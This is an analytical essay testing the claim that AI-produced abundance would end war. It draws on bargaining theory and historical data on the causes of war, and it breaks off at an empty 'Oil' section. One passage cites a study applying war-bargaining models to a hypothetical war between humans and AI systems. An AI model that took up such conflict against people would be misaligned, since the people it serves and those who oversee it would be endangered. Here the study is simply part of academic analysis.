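# Could Advanced AI End War by Ending Scarcity?

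## The argument that abundance would end war

The idea that material plenty would bring peace is old in political thought. In its simplest form, it holds that people fight because there is not enough of something, and would stop if there were enough of everything. Several people who build or study artificial intelligence have revived the idea in the 2020s. They expect AI that outdoes people at science and engineering to raise the supply of energy, water, food and minerals far above what any economy has yet produced. Some of their colleagues expect the same abundance but doubt that it would bring peace. The two groups disagree about whether wars are fought over things that wealth can buy.

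Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the AI company Google DeepMind and a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, gave the hopeful view in an April 2025 interview with TIME magazine, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. The interviewer, Perrigo, asked how people would come to share the "radical abundance" that Hassabis expects from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans. Hassabis replied by explaining what he means by abundance. If AI helps to solve fusion, better batteries and superconductors, he said, energy would cost close to nothing. Countries could then use cheap energy to turn sea water into fresh water, so they would no longer lack fresh water. They could also split sea water into hydrogen and oxygen to make rocket fuel, and cheap rocket fuel would open the asteroids to mining.

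Perrigo objected that land is finite and that somebody will still get rich from the asteroids. Hassabis agreed that many things are finite today, "which then means it's a zero-sum game in the end", but said he was picturing a world that was no longer zero-sum, at least for resources. He said people would "probably" still want power, and politics would have to deal with that. He called scarcity a major source of conflict, but not the only one.

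His timetable is loose. In the TIME interview he allowed decades for building the infrastructure in space. Two months later Wilkins, in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (2025), reported him as saying that AGI would let people colonize the galaxy "beginning in 2030". The two statements are consistent if 2030 is the start of decades of building, but then most of the promised abundance would come long after the AI is developed.

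### Zero-sum games, rival goods and abundance

"Zero-sum" is a term from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A situation is zero-sum if one side's gain always equals the other's loss. For example, suppose two countries, A and B, draw on the same river. The flow never changes, each country can pump lightly or heavily, and pumping costs nothing. The table shows the change in each country's water supply compared with an even split, with A's number first.

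| | B pumps lightly | B pumps heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **A pumps lightly** | 0, 0 | −2, +2 |
| **A pumps heavily** | +2, −2 | 0, 0 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to zero. No outcome is better for both countries than any other, so they have nothing to negotiate about.

Now let the same two countries decide whether to help pay for a desalination plant that serves them both.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
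|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | +3, +3 | −1, +2 |
| **A does not pay** | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Here the sums run from 0 to 6, and if both countries pay, both gain. Game theorists call these joint gains. The river is as finite as before, but the countries can now do something besides take water from each other. So a limited supply does not by itself make a situation zero-sum, and Hassabis moves too quickly from "finite" to "zero-sum." Joint gains don't guarantee harmony, because A and B could still quarrel over whether to split the plant's six units three and three or five and one.

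A stake is whatever the parties to a conflict are contesting, such as land, income, rank, rule or safety. A good is rival if one person's use prevents another's, as with drinking water but not a weather forecast. Abundance means a supply of material goods so large that, in practice, one party's use no longer limits another's. The supply doesn't have to be unlimited, which would be impossible in a finite universe. Air is an everyday example. Each lungful is rival because no two people can breathe the same one, but there is enough air that nobody on the surface of the earth competes for it.

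In the terms of the first table, abundance would make each country's number the same however much water the other pumped. That is a bigger change than the joint gains in the second table, which still leave the two countries with a bargain to strike. With abundance, they would have nothing to bargain over, at least as far as water goes. People who talk of escaping a "zero-sum world" can mean either joint gains or abundance.

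### The argument in premises

Hassabis was giving an interview and did not lay out a proof. Written as steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. People have fought wars over goods in limited supply.
2. Advanced AI could remove the limits on those goods.
3. Where supply does not limit anyone, no one gains by fighting.

Therefore advanced AI could end war.

As stated, the premises are too weak to support the conclusion. Suppose two states are fighting over an oil field and also over which of them will govern the people who live there. Plentiful energy removes the first reason to fight but not the second. For the argument to show that war would end altogether, premise 1 has to cover every war and everything the sides are fighting over.

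The argument has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that abundance would leave nothing to contest. It is false if people will fight for even one thing that no increase in output can supply. The weak version is that abundance would leave fewer quarrels worth a war, because some stakes would disappear and others would shrink. The existence of things that output can't supply doesn't refute this version, because it is a claim about amounts. Testing it means asking how many wars were fought over goods, and how far goods motivated each one. Hassabis says "major source" and "probably", so he is committed only to the weak version.

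Premise 3 is nearly true by definition for the abundant good itself, but not for the means of producing it. A country that relies on its neighbour's desalination plants has all the water it wants until the neighbour switches them off, so the plants may be worth seizing even when water is plentiful. The premise holds only if each party also has a source that no one else can cut off.

The weak claim might be true for two reasons. The first is that the richer people are, the less they gain by taking more, an effect the engineer Eric Drexler has quantified. The second is that people may be more generous when they have plenty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2024 book *Deep Utopia* imagines life after AI has made human labour unnecessary, says in Big Think's *Philosopher Nick Bostrom's predictions on life in an AI utopia* that people find it easier to be generous when they are doing well,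 and that a shortage leaves them to settle only "who is going to starve". He expects AI to provide "an enormously big pie", given the right economic policies. The first reason could hold without the second, since a rich state may have little to gain from a neighbour's territory and still feel no generosity towards the neighbour.

The same article supports premise 1 with a 1954 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who brought two groups of 11-year-old boys to a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. According to Big Think, the groups lived side by side with only a few insults and scowls until Sherif limited their resources and made them compete for food. Fist fights then broke out, and adults had to hold the boys back. Sherif concluded that scarcity was one of the main causes of human conflict.

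That is a simplified version. The research report that Sherif and his colleagues later published centres on a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other contests, with a trophy, medals and pocket knives for the winning side. Pocket knives were not scarce in Oklahoma in 1954. The losing boys went without because the rules allowed only one winning side, and buying more knives would not have changed that. The experiment is decent evidence that competition for a prize can set groups against each other, but much weaker evidence that a shortage of goods was to blame.

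### Fuller's version and the debate of 2026

Buckminster Fuller, the American designer best known for the geodesic dome, defended something close to the strong claim decades before modern AI. He started from a trend that he named ephemeralization, in which technology does more and more with less and less material. Governments, he thought, had armed themselves on the assumption that the earth could never support everyone, so that survival came down to "you or me". In *Critical Path* (1981) he wrote that engineering had overturned the assumption. Everyone alive could now live better than anyone had lived before, and war was therefore obsolete. (David Hume had reached a neighbouring conclusion in 1751, that rules of justice would be pointless if nature gave everyone everything.)

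Fuller was describing what the technology of his own day could already do. The world economy has more than doubled since then, and wars have continued. His defenders can fairly reply that plenty was feasible but nobody delivered it. But if plenty can be technically within reach for forty years without reaching everyone, then premise 2 is not enough, because someone must also choose to distribute the goods.

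In July 2026, Elon Musk told *The Economist* that by 2036 AI and robots will produce so many goods and services that money will no longer matter. He reasoned that people want money only for what it buys, and that machines will make more than anyone could consume. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla added a condition: "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Khosla regards inventing the means of abundance and finding the political will to share it fairly as separate problems.

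In 2022 Hassabis said that radical abundance should leave less room for inequality. In the TIME interview, Perrigo quoted this back to him and suggested that spreading the wealth would take a major political revolution. Hassabis replied that he hadn't spent much time on the question, that top economists should be thinking about it, and that the new era would probably need a new political philosophy.

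These exchanges about sharing are relevant to war, although none of them was about it. People also fight wars over who governs, and if whoever governs decides who receives the machines' output, the right to govern becomes more valuable as that output grows.

### Hobbes's three causes of quarrel

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes listed three causes of quarrel in *Leviathan* (1651), and his list shows how many of the causes of war the argument addresses. He wrote that competition makes people attack for gain, distrust (which he called "diffidence") makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack for reputation.

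The argument from abundance concerns wars fought for gain. Hobbes also began with gain, describing two people who become enemies over something they both want but cannot both enjoy, which is close to a definition of a rival good. But he wrote that people who use violence for gain seek to become masters of other men's wives, children and persons as well as their cattle. Technology that can supply any number of cattle still cannot give two rulers command of the same people.

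Abundance would do even less to prevent fights over reputation, because factories can't produce more esteem. Hobbes thought that people would fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion", or any other sign that someone thought too little of them.

An optimist can make a decent case that abundance would also reduce wars fought for safety. A farmer who fears the neighbours because they are hungry has less to fear once they are fed. If the desire for gain is what makes others dangerous, removing it should also reduce distrust, and the argument would then cover two of Hobbes's causes of war, gain and safety.

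Hobbes observed that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires. Others would happily stay within modest bounds, but they can't survive next to such people by only defending themselves, so they have to expand their power too. A few conquerors are enough to start this, and so is the mere suspicion that they exist. Abundance would therefore remove safety as a motive for war only if every state were confident that no rival wants power or glory for its own sake.

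Hassabis isn't confident of that, because he expects the desire for power to outlast scarcity. When Perrigo asked him about Google's sale of AI services, including DeepMind's technology, to the militaries of the United States and Israel, he defended the company's change of course by saying that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. These worries are about safety and political rule, so he evidently thinks today's dangers come partly from something other than scarcity. That view is compatible with believing that abundance will remove a major cause of war.

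### Amodei's doubt

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and his economic forecasts are at least as bold as those of Hassabis. *Machines of Loving Grace*, which he published in October 2024, describes a "dream scenario" in which the economies of developing countries grow by 20% a year. But even if disease, poverty and inequality were much reduced, Amodei saw "no strong reason" to believe that AI would favour peace and democracy in the way that it would favour health and the relief of poverty.

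Amodei's reason is that conflict is adversarial. More intelligence helps people fight malaria because the parasite can't use AI against them. In a war both sides can use AI, and nothing guarantees that the better side will gain more from it. Amodei grants that economic development has tended to bring democracy and peace, but he calls the trend very loose and notes that people have often relied on it too soon. At the start of the twentieth century, they thought they had put war behind them. Later, American policymakers expected trade to liberalize China as it grew richer. Because these examples were chosen for their failure, they can't show how loose the trend is, but they are evidence against treating it as a law.

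Amodei's own plan for peace instead uses abundance as a side payment, something of value that one party hands over to make a settlement acceptable. He proposes an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for advanced AI, keeps key resources such as chips from its adversaries, and builds clear military superiority. The coalition then offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its strategy, until even its opponents do better by accepting the offer than by competing. The offer comes with a threat, and the plan also depends on the coalition being able to withhold the benefits. For a country outside the coalition, the goods are therefore not abundant in the sense defined above, since another party decides whether it gets them.

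In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* described his 2024 essay as having suggested that AI could contribute to enormous advances in several fields, including global peace. This summary is more optimistic than the 2024 text itself, and more optimistic than the rest of the new essay, which warns that if one country's military alone controlled a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", other countries would be as helpless as mice in a war against humans. Amodei is also unsure that nuclear weapons would still deter an attack, because powerful AI might find ways to locate and strike the submarines that carry them. The danger in this scenario comes from one state gaining the means to dominate the rest, not from any shortage of goods, and it would be the same if every state were rich.

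By September 2026, Amodei was expressing both his hope and his fear in the same essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) opens with the prospect of "a world of abundance and empowerment" and a renaissance of democracy and freedom, but does not include peace in that list. The essay argues for slowing the development of AI, which would require some cooperation with China. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser complained that Amodei had made this harder by calling China "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". Whether or not the complaint is fair, those words express distrust, Hobbes's second cause, even though Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within ten years.

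## Why war over a fixed prize is not a zero-sum game

Hassabis reasoned that if goods are finite, people are playing a zero-sum game. The two countries on the river escaped that game by building a desalination plant. Now suppose two states want the same piece of land, and nobody can make more of it. Although dividing the land is zero-sum, a war over it is not, because the war also kills people and destroys property on both sides without giving anyone an equal gain.

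In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon built a theory of war on the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. Historians often explain a war by showing that the attacker expected to gain more than it would lose. Fearon objected that this is incomplete, because whatever the result of a war, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand without fighting. An explanation of a war between rational states therefore also has to include what kept them from making such a deal.

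### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth V to each. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by C_A and B's by C_B, whoever wins.

On average, A gets pV − C_A from fighting, so it prefers any settlement that gives it more than that. B gets (1 − p)V − C_B on average. If a settlement gives A the amount x, B keeps V − x, and B prefers the settlement as long as V − x is more than (1 − p)V − C_B. Rearranged, that means x must be less than pV + C_B. Both states therefore prefer peace whenever

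pV − C_A < x < pV + C_B.

This is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is C_A + C_B, the total cost of the war, so the range exists whenever war costs anything.

For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, A has a 60% chance of winning it, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war. B can expect 40 − 10 = 30, so B would give up as much as 70 to avoid a war. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both of them than war.

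| | A's result | B's result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement giving A 55 | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Settlement giving A 65 | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| War, on average | 50 | 30 | 80 |

The choice between the two settlements is zero-sum because A's gain of 10 is B's loss of 10, and this gives the two states plenty to argue about. But the payoffs in the war row add up to only 80, so both states have an interest in avoiding war and keeping the other 20.

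Military strength affects the terms of a deal more than whether both sides would benefit from one. If A's chance of winning rises to 80%, the range of shares for A that both sides prefer to war moves up to 70–90 and is still 20 wide. B has to concede more but would still do better by conceding than by fighting.

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. The two sides must be able to divide the prize finely enough for some division to fall within the bargaining range. There must be a true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it exactly. And neither side may enjoy gambling, meaning that it would prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to half of it for certain. If both sides dislike gambling, there is a bargaining range even when war costs nothing. Fearon doubted that many leaders had been gamblers on this scale, though he allowed that Hitler might have been one.

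Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that this way of thinking has displaced an older one in widely used international relations textbooks. Under the older theory, scholars considered a war explained once they had found what a state wanted. The argument from abundance also treats the motive as the explanation. Lake and Wan treat a conflict of interest as necessary for war but not sufficient. They point out that scholars used to study mostly the wars that happened. Once scholars also counted the pairs of states that could have fought and didn't, war turned out to be rare, even between states with real conflicts of interest. This counts against the view that scarcity is enough to cause war, because nearly every pair of neighbours could quarrel over something scarce.

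### Private information and the motive to bluff

Fearon found three ways rational states could still end up at war. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it. They may face a commitment problem, where one side can't bind itself to a deal it will later want to break, for instance because its power is growing. Or they may be disputing something that can't be divided, although Fearon found this explanation less convincing because states can usually add a side payment.

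Private information can hide the bargaining range from both states. In the example, both knew that A had a 60% chance of winning. Suppose instead that A thinks its chance is 75%, while B thinks A's chance is 50%. A expects 75 − 10 = 65 from a war and will accept nothing less. B expects to lose 50 of the prize on average and will concede at most 50 + 10 = 60, so no division satisfies both.

In general, A insists on at least 100 times its estimate of its own chances of winning, minus 10, and B concedes at most 100 times its estimate of A's chances, plus 10. Bargaining therefore fails when A's estimate is more than 20 percentage points higher than B's. If A's estimate is lower than B's, more deals are acceptable to both sides than if the two estimates matched. The 20 points are the combined costs of war as a share of the prize, so if the prize were worth 200 and the costs stayed the same, the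 largest gap that still allowed a deal would be 10 points.

Fearon did not think this was a full explanation. If the two governments are rational, each knows that the other has secrets, so they could share their information, agree on an estimate and find a deal. He argued that they don't because each side also wants a good deal, and can get a better one by looking stronger or more determined than it is.

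The same problem can cause a war even if the two sides agree exactly on who would win. Suppose A again has a 60% chance of winning but doesn't know how much a war would hurt B. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B's costs are 10, in which case B would concede up to 70, and a 20% chance that they are only 2, in which case B would concede no more than 62. A could demand 62 and be sure of peace. If it demands 70, it has an 80% chance of getting 70 and a 20% chance of a war worth 50 to it, which averages 66. If A is rational and doesn't mind risk, it will demand 70 despite the chance of war.

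If B tells A that its costs are low, A has no reason to believe it, because a B with high costs would say the same thing to get A to demand 62 instead of 70. A therefore ignores whatever B says. Fearon proved that, in a model of this kind, statements B can make without penalty change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, provided A does not pick its demands at random.

To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined state would be afraid to do, such as mobilizing its troops or making a public promise that it can't break without humiliation. A less determined state would avoid these steps partly because they can lead to war. To prove that it would fight, a state may therefore have to run a real risk of a war it doesn't want.

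In July 1914 Germany was backing Austria-Hungary's plans to crush Serbia, and needed to know whether Russia would fight. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did not want to look like the aggressor, so he concealed how firmly Germany supported Austria and pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary didn't see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become hard for Austria and Germany to back down.

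The 1904 war between Russia and Japan fits the other version of the problem, a disagreement about strength. The two countries were contesting Korea and Manchuria, and Japan repeatedly offered compromises. Russian leaders refused because they were almost certain they would win and did not believe Japan would dare to attack. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it struck immediately. The Japanese had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far their own army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about the army, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped Russia defeat it. The territory was scarce, but the two governments could have divided it if they had agreed on how a war would turn out.

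Fearon offered these cases as illustrations, so they can't show how many wars began this way. If hidden military strength were often important, leaders who saw an opponent stand firm should sometimes have concluded that the opponent was stronger than they had thought, but Fearon acknowledged that he knew of no clear case. Leaders often revise their view of how willing the other side is to fight, so the evidence is better for hidden resolve than for hidden strength.

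AI may make military strength harder to judge. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a possible war between humans and AI systems. Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, partly because AI's capabilities are hard to measure and partly because they would be fighting with new kinds of weapons. Two human governments whose armies relied on AI would face the same difficulties. However rich they were, they could still disagree by more than 20 points about their chances of winning.

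### Leaders who do not bear the costs

Fearon's model treats each state as one person who bears the losses of war. In reality, the person who orders a war rarely fights in it. Fearon thought this was very important in practice but left it aside because he wanted to know whether states that considered all their losses could still go to war.

This change alone does not rule out peace. If A's leader bears none of the costs in the original example, he will accept no less than 60, up from 50, and the bargaining range shrinks to 60–70. If neither leader bears any costs, the only division both will accept is exactly 60 for A, which makes peace fragile.

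In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) studied leaders whose incentives are more distorted than that. They define a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by his share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs a war as the country as a whole would. A dictator who keeps most of the plunder or a general who wins personal recognition or power has a bias above 1. An elected leader who expects to be thrown out after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

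In one of their examples, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. Fighting costs each country 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country's expected gain from victory is therefore 20, and its expected loss is 30, made up of 20 from defeat and 10 from the fighting. An unbiased leader stays at peace because the loss is larger than the gain. A leader with a bias of 3 counts the gain as 60 and attacks, as would any leader with a bias above 1.5.

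If only one leader has a bias of 3, the other can buy peace by handing over 10, which is exactly what an unbiased leader would pay to avoid the war. If both have a bias of 3, both want to fight and no payment can stop them, even though each side knows everything about the other. Jackson and Morelli also proved that two countries with unbiased leaders will never fight if they can make payments to each other and the recipient can commit to peace.

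Citizens may not want to choose unbiased leaders, even though that would be an obvious remedy. If the other country's leader is unbiased, a country with a biased leader collects the 10, and so each population would like its own leader to be the frightening one. More goods also would not cure the bias of a leader who fights for recognition or power.

### Kirshner's criticism

The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner criticized the rationalist approach in 2000 and restated his criticism in *Classical Realism in World Politics* (2023). He mainly disputes Fearon's assumption that two rational people with the same information must reach the same estimate of who would win. Kirshner thinks this is plainly false. Thoughtful and dispassionate experts often look at the same evidence and expect very different outcomes.

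Kirshner blames the mistake on the economic idea of rational expectations, which assumes that everyone knows roughly the correct model of the economy. The economist Thomas Sargent described the assumption this way: "All agents inside the model, the econometrician, and God share the same model." Kirshner replies that leaders hold different theories about what causes wars and how wars unfold, so they could still disagree even if they shared all their secret information.

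Kirshner adds that war involves uncertainty and not just risk. With a risk, people can calculate the probability, such as the 4 in 36 chance of rolling a five with two dice. Nobody can calculate the chance of winning a war that way.

I would be wrong to treat this as fatal to the whole approach, and Fearon had anticipated part of it.

He called this "bounded rationality", meaning that people differ in how well they cope with a complicated problem, and he allowed that it might cause more disagreements about strength than military secrets do. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, defend the usual practice of starting both sides from the same beliefs, but they accept that a model can be consistent if the sides start from different ones. In the example, a gap of 25 points prevents a deal whether it comes from secrets or from rival theories of war.

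Some rationalist explanations also don't require the two sides to disagree about who would win. When A demanded 70 without knowing B's costs, both sides put A's chances at 60%. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar call this kind of gamble the risk-return trade-off. They use it, along with costly signals, to defend the older idea that wars start when both sides are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay had called that idea incoherent in 2007.

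Kirshner's point about uncertainty is a stronger objection. If there is no true probability of victory, Fearon can't say that rational states must know that a mutually acceptable deal exists. But war is still wasteful, because whoever wins, both sides could have had the same outcome without the deaths. Fearon's puzzle therefore remains, though Kirshner's criticism weakens one of his solutions to it. The criticism also makes peace look harder to secure, because two states with different theories of war could share all their information and still disagree about who would win.

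### What this means for scarcity

Two states competing for a fixed prize can have a better option than war, so scarcity is not sufficient for war. A full explanation of why they fight must also include whatever blocked a settlement, such as a bluff that nobody could check or a leader who stood to gain from fighting.

These obstacles are not sufficient to cause war either. Fearon conceded that private information and the motive to bluff are always present in international politics, so they can't by themselves explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. Gartzke went further in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999). He argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but leave its outbreak partly random, so we can't fully explain why a particular war occurred.

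The argument from abundance could still hold, because removing a cause of war can prevent war even if that cause is not sufficient to produce one. If A and B no longer care who has the land, they will not fight over it, however badly they misjudge each other's armies. But abundance can prevent war this way only if it removes everything at stake. The two states with the oil field would still have to bargain over who governs the people there, and they could fail to agree for the same reasons as before.

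## What past wars have been fought over

The argument from abundance assumes that people have fought wars over scarce goods. Some wars clearly fit, but both the strong and the weak version of the argument depend on how many do. Several political scientists have recorded what each war of the last few centuries was about, and their figures can be used to check this assumption.

One scholar found that material gain motivated fewer than one war in ten, while others found that land was at stake in most armed conflicts between states. Both findings can be true, because a state may want land for reasons unrelated to what it produces.

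### Issues and motives

Kalevi Holsti (1991), in *Peace and War*, covered 177 wars and armed interventions between 1648 and 1989. He recorded what states were fighting about, not why they fought. A war could have several issues, and each side could have its own. For the Crimean War of 1853–56, for example, he listed Russia's issues as protecting fellow Orthodox Christians, creating new states in Wallachia and Moldavia (now mostly in Romania), and gaining strategic territory. For Britain and France he listed the balance of power and the survival of the Ottoman Empire.

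Holsti found territory at stake in about two-thirds of the wars between 1715 and 1814, but in only about a quarter of those after 1945. Disputes over trade and navigation, which come closest to a contest over scarce goods, were also prominent in the eighteenth century. After 1945, states fought over national liberation or over who should govern a country about as often as they fought over territory.

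These are Holsti's own judgements, and he gave no procedure for others to reproduce the list. It is not obvious, for example, why he listed "strategic territory" as an issue for Russia in 1853 but not for Britain. He also counted Germany's takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1938–39 as a war, although the Czechoslovak army did not resist, because he believed Hitler would have fought if it had.

Richard Ned Lebow studied the motives for wars between states from 1648 to 2008 in his book *Why Nations Fight* and his article *The Past and Future of War*, both published in 2010. From a list of roughly 150 wars, he kept the 94 that killed more than 1,000 people and involved at least one great power or country on the way to becoming one. He then read historians' accounts, and sometimes original documents, to decide who started each war and why.

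He used five categories. Security means fear for a state's territory, independence or regime. Interest means the pursuit of wealth, and standing means a state's rank among other states. The last two are revenge and "other", which includes colonial rebellions and wars that leaders started for domestic political reasons.

| Motive for starting the war | Wars | Share of the 94 wars |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 62 | 66% |
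| Security | 19 | 20% |
| Revenge | 11 | 12% |
| Interest | 8 | 9% |
| Other | 7 | 7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some wars had more than one motive. Lebow's own percentages are a little lower (58% for standing and 7% for interest) because he divided by the 107 motives instead of the 94 wars.

If Lebow is right, the premise is seriously weakened, since the search for wealth helped to start only 8 of the 94 wars. His numbers are open to question, though, because he made the judgements himself and, two years before the book came out, had published a theory in which the desire for esteem drives much of international politics. He tried to correct for this by choosing other motives over standing whenever he could. For the First World War, for example, he counted security equally with standing, although he thought standing mattered more. Still, a historian with a different theory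 could have read the same documents and classified the wars differently.

His choice of wars matters at least as much. Lebow left out civil wars and wars between small states. Great powers and states that hope to become their equals have the most reason to care about rank, so their wars were probably fought over standing more often than wars in general. His list also omits most of the fighting in which Europeans took land from peoples they did not recognize as states, where greed is a likelier motive than in a war between France and Austria. He recorded the motives of whoever started each war, but as Lebow (2013) pointed out, security was a primary concern of every state that came under attack.

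### Why states want land

Much of the other research on what states fight about concerns territory. In *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, Vasquez and Henehan (2001) took a catalogue of disputes in which one state threatened or used force against another, and sorted them by whether the challenger wanted to change a border, a government or a policy. They found that territorial disputes were generally more likely to end in war. According to War on the Rocks, Paul Hensel and Hein Goemans found that 85% of fatal armed conflicts between states since 1945 involved a territorial issue.

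In the Belfer Center's *Grounds for Hope* (2014), Dominic Johnson and Monica Toft attribute between one-quarter and three-quarters of all wars to territorial disputes, depending on the method of measurement. Even the low end of that range is well above Lebow's 9% for interest.

The gap mostly disappears once we separate land from the reason for wanting it. Lebow has no category for land. He wrote that states fighting for revenge are almost always trying to recover territory lost in an earlier war, so one study can classify a war as territorial while another classifies the same war as revenge. Four cases show how differently he classified states that wanted to hold or control land.

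| War | Land in question | Motive, according to Lebow |
|---|---|---|
| Austria against Prussia, eighteenth century | Silesia | Revenge |
| United States against Spain, 1898 | Cuba, Puerto Rico, the Philippines | Standing and security |
| Soviet Union against Finland, 1939 | Finnish border territory | Security |
| Iraq against Kuwait, 1990 | Kuwait and its oil | Interest, as a major reason |

One way to test whether a war was fought over resources is to ask whether the attacker would still have wanted the land if it could have had everything the land produced for nothing. The Soviet Union would have, because Stalin wanted the Finnish border further from Leningrad. The United States also had aims that free goods would not have met. President McKinley and many senators wanted to establish the country as a great power, and they feared the yellow fever that was spreading from Cuba to the Gulf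 states. Iraq would have had much less reason to take Kuwait if it could have had the oil for nothing.

The label "territorial" also covers disputes in which nobody contests who owns the land. Douglas Gibler's *What They Fight For* separates fights over ownership from other kinds of territorial dispute, such as border violations, quarrels over fishing rights and the pursuit of rebels into a neighbouring country. Quarrels over fishing rights are a clear case of scarcity, but anyone who counts all territorial disputes as "resource conflict" also includes raids on rebel camps, which have nothing to do with scarcity.

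Johnson and Toft were most puzzled by wars over land with little material or strategic value, and they looked to evolutionary biology for an explanation. Many animals defend territory because it gives them secure access to food and mates. If humans inherited some of the same disposition, it would suit the costs and benefits their ancestors faced, and it could make people fight for land today even when the land is worth little and they are likely to lose. On this account, scarcity is part of the reason people care so much about territory, but ending scarcity would not make them stop caring. The evidence in the brief for this hypothesis comes largely from game theory and from animals, and it doesn't show how much this feeling about territory contributes to any particular war.

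Toft's *Territory and war* (2014) reviewed four decades of research and concluded that territory would remain a core issue in explaining how wars start and escalate.

### When people stopped thinking of wealth as finite

Most of the few wars that Lebow attributes to wealth date from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when governments followed mercantilism. Mercantilists thought that the world held a fixed amount of wealth, so that one country could grow richer only if another grew poorer. Adam Smith and later economists argued that trade and the division of labour could make both countries richer. In Lebow's view, once political leaders accepted this, they almost entirely stopped fighting for material gain.

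This is probably the best historical support for Hassabis's idea that the world would be more peaceful if it were no longer zero-sum. But Europe in the early nineteenth century did not have abundance. It was poor by modern standards, and most of its people worked the land. According to Lebow, leaders had come to see joint gains that had been available all along, like the two countries on the river that realize they could build a desalination plant. He wrote that war became less useful to states mainly because of changes in ideas, not in material conditions.

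If so, governments got most of this benefit long ago, when their leaders learned that trade is worth more than plunder. AI could only add to the gains from trade.

The numbers are too small to be strong evidence. Lebow counted six wars fought for interest before 1800 and about three after, so if he misjudged two or three cases, little of the trend would remain. His least ambiguous example is the European takeover of Egypt in 1882, more than a century after Smith published *The Wealth of Nations*.

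### Hunger and violence in small societies

All of these studies concern states, which have treasuries and can buy food abroad. The evidence that shortage leads to violence is stronger for societies without states.

Mark Allen and colleagues tested this in *Resource Scarcity Drives Lethal Aggression Among Prehistoric Hunter-Gatherers in Central California* (2016). They used records of thousands of burials dating from about 1,500 years ago to the eighteenth century, and noted which skeletons had wounds from arrows and other sharp weapons and which had skull injuries from blows. They then compared the injury rate in each part of the region with two possible causes. One was scarcity, measured by how much plant matter the local environment produces in a year. The other was political complexity, since people might fight mainly because powerful leaders make them.

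Sharp wounds were the most common injury, found on about 7% of the skeletons, and they were more frequent where the land produced less. Scarcity predicted them better than political complexity did. Blows to the skull were related to neither, and the researchers suggested that they came from a different kind of violence at close quarters. So even among hunter-gatherers, scarcity seems to explain only some of the violence.

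Allen and colleagues compared places, so their thousands of skeletons provide far fewer independent observations. They also estimated the land's productivity from modern satellite data. And an arrowhead in a rib isn't evidence of whether the archer was after food. Still, scarcity explained the violence better than the rival explanation they tested.

Carol and Melvin Ember's *Resource Unpredictability, Mistrust, and War* (1992) studied a standard sample of 186 societies, most of them preindustrial. Coders read anthropologists' descriptions of each society and rated how often it went to war, how often its people went hungry, and whether droughts, floods, pests or other disasters threatened to destroy their food.

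The threat of unpredictable disaster was the best predictor of war, especially in societies without a state. Chronic shortage did not predict war once the Embers took that threat into account. They concluded that people mostly fought because they feared future loss. A group can plan for a shortage that comes every spring by storing grain or keeping its numbers down. It can't plan this way for the loss of its harvest in some unknown year out of ten, but it can seize extra land from its neighbours while it is still strong enough. The Embers found that the winners of wars usually did take land or other resources. They also found more war in societies that brought up children to distrust other people, and suggested that fear of nature contributed to people's fear of each other.

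Because this is a correlation across societies, something else may have caused both the fear and the fighting. If the Embers are right, though, how sure people are of getting goods matters more than the average supply. People could still be afraid in an AI economy that produced ten times what everyone needed if they thought it might fail one year or a neighbour could cut them off, and calmer in one that produced much less but that they trusted. Hobbes would have classed wars driven by this fear as fought for safety as much as for gain.

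### Oil

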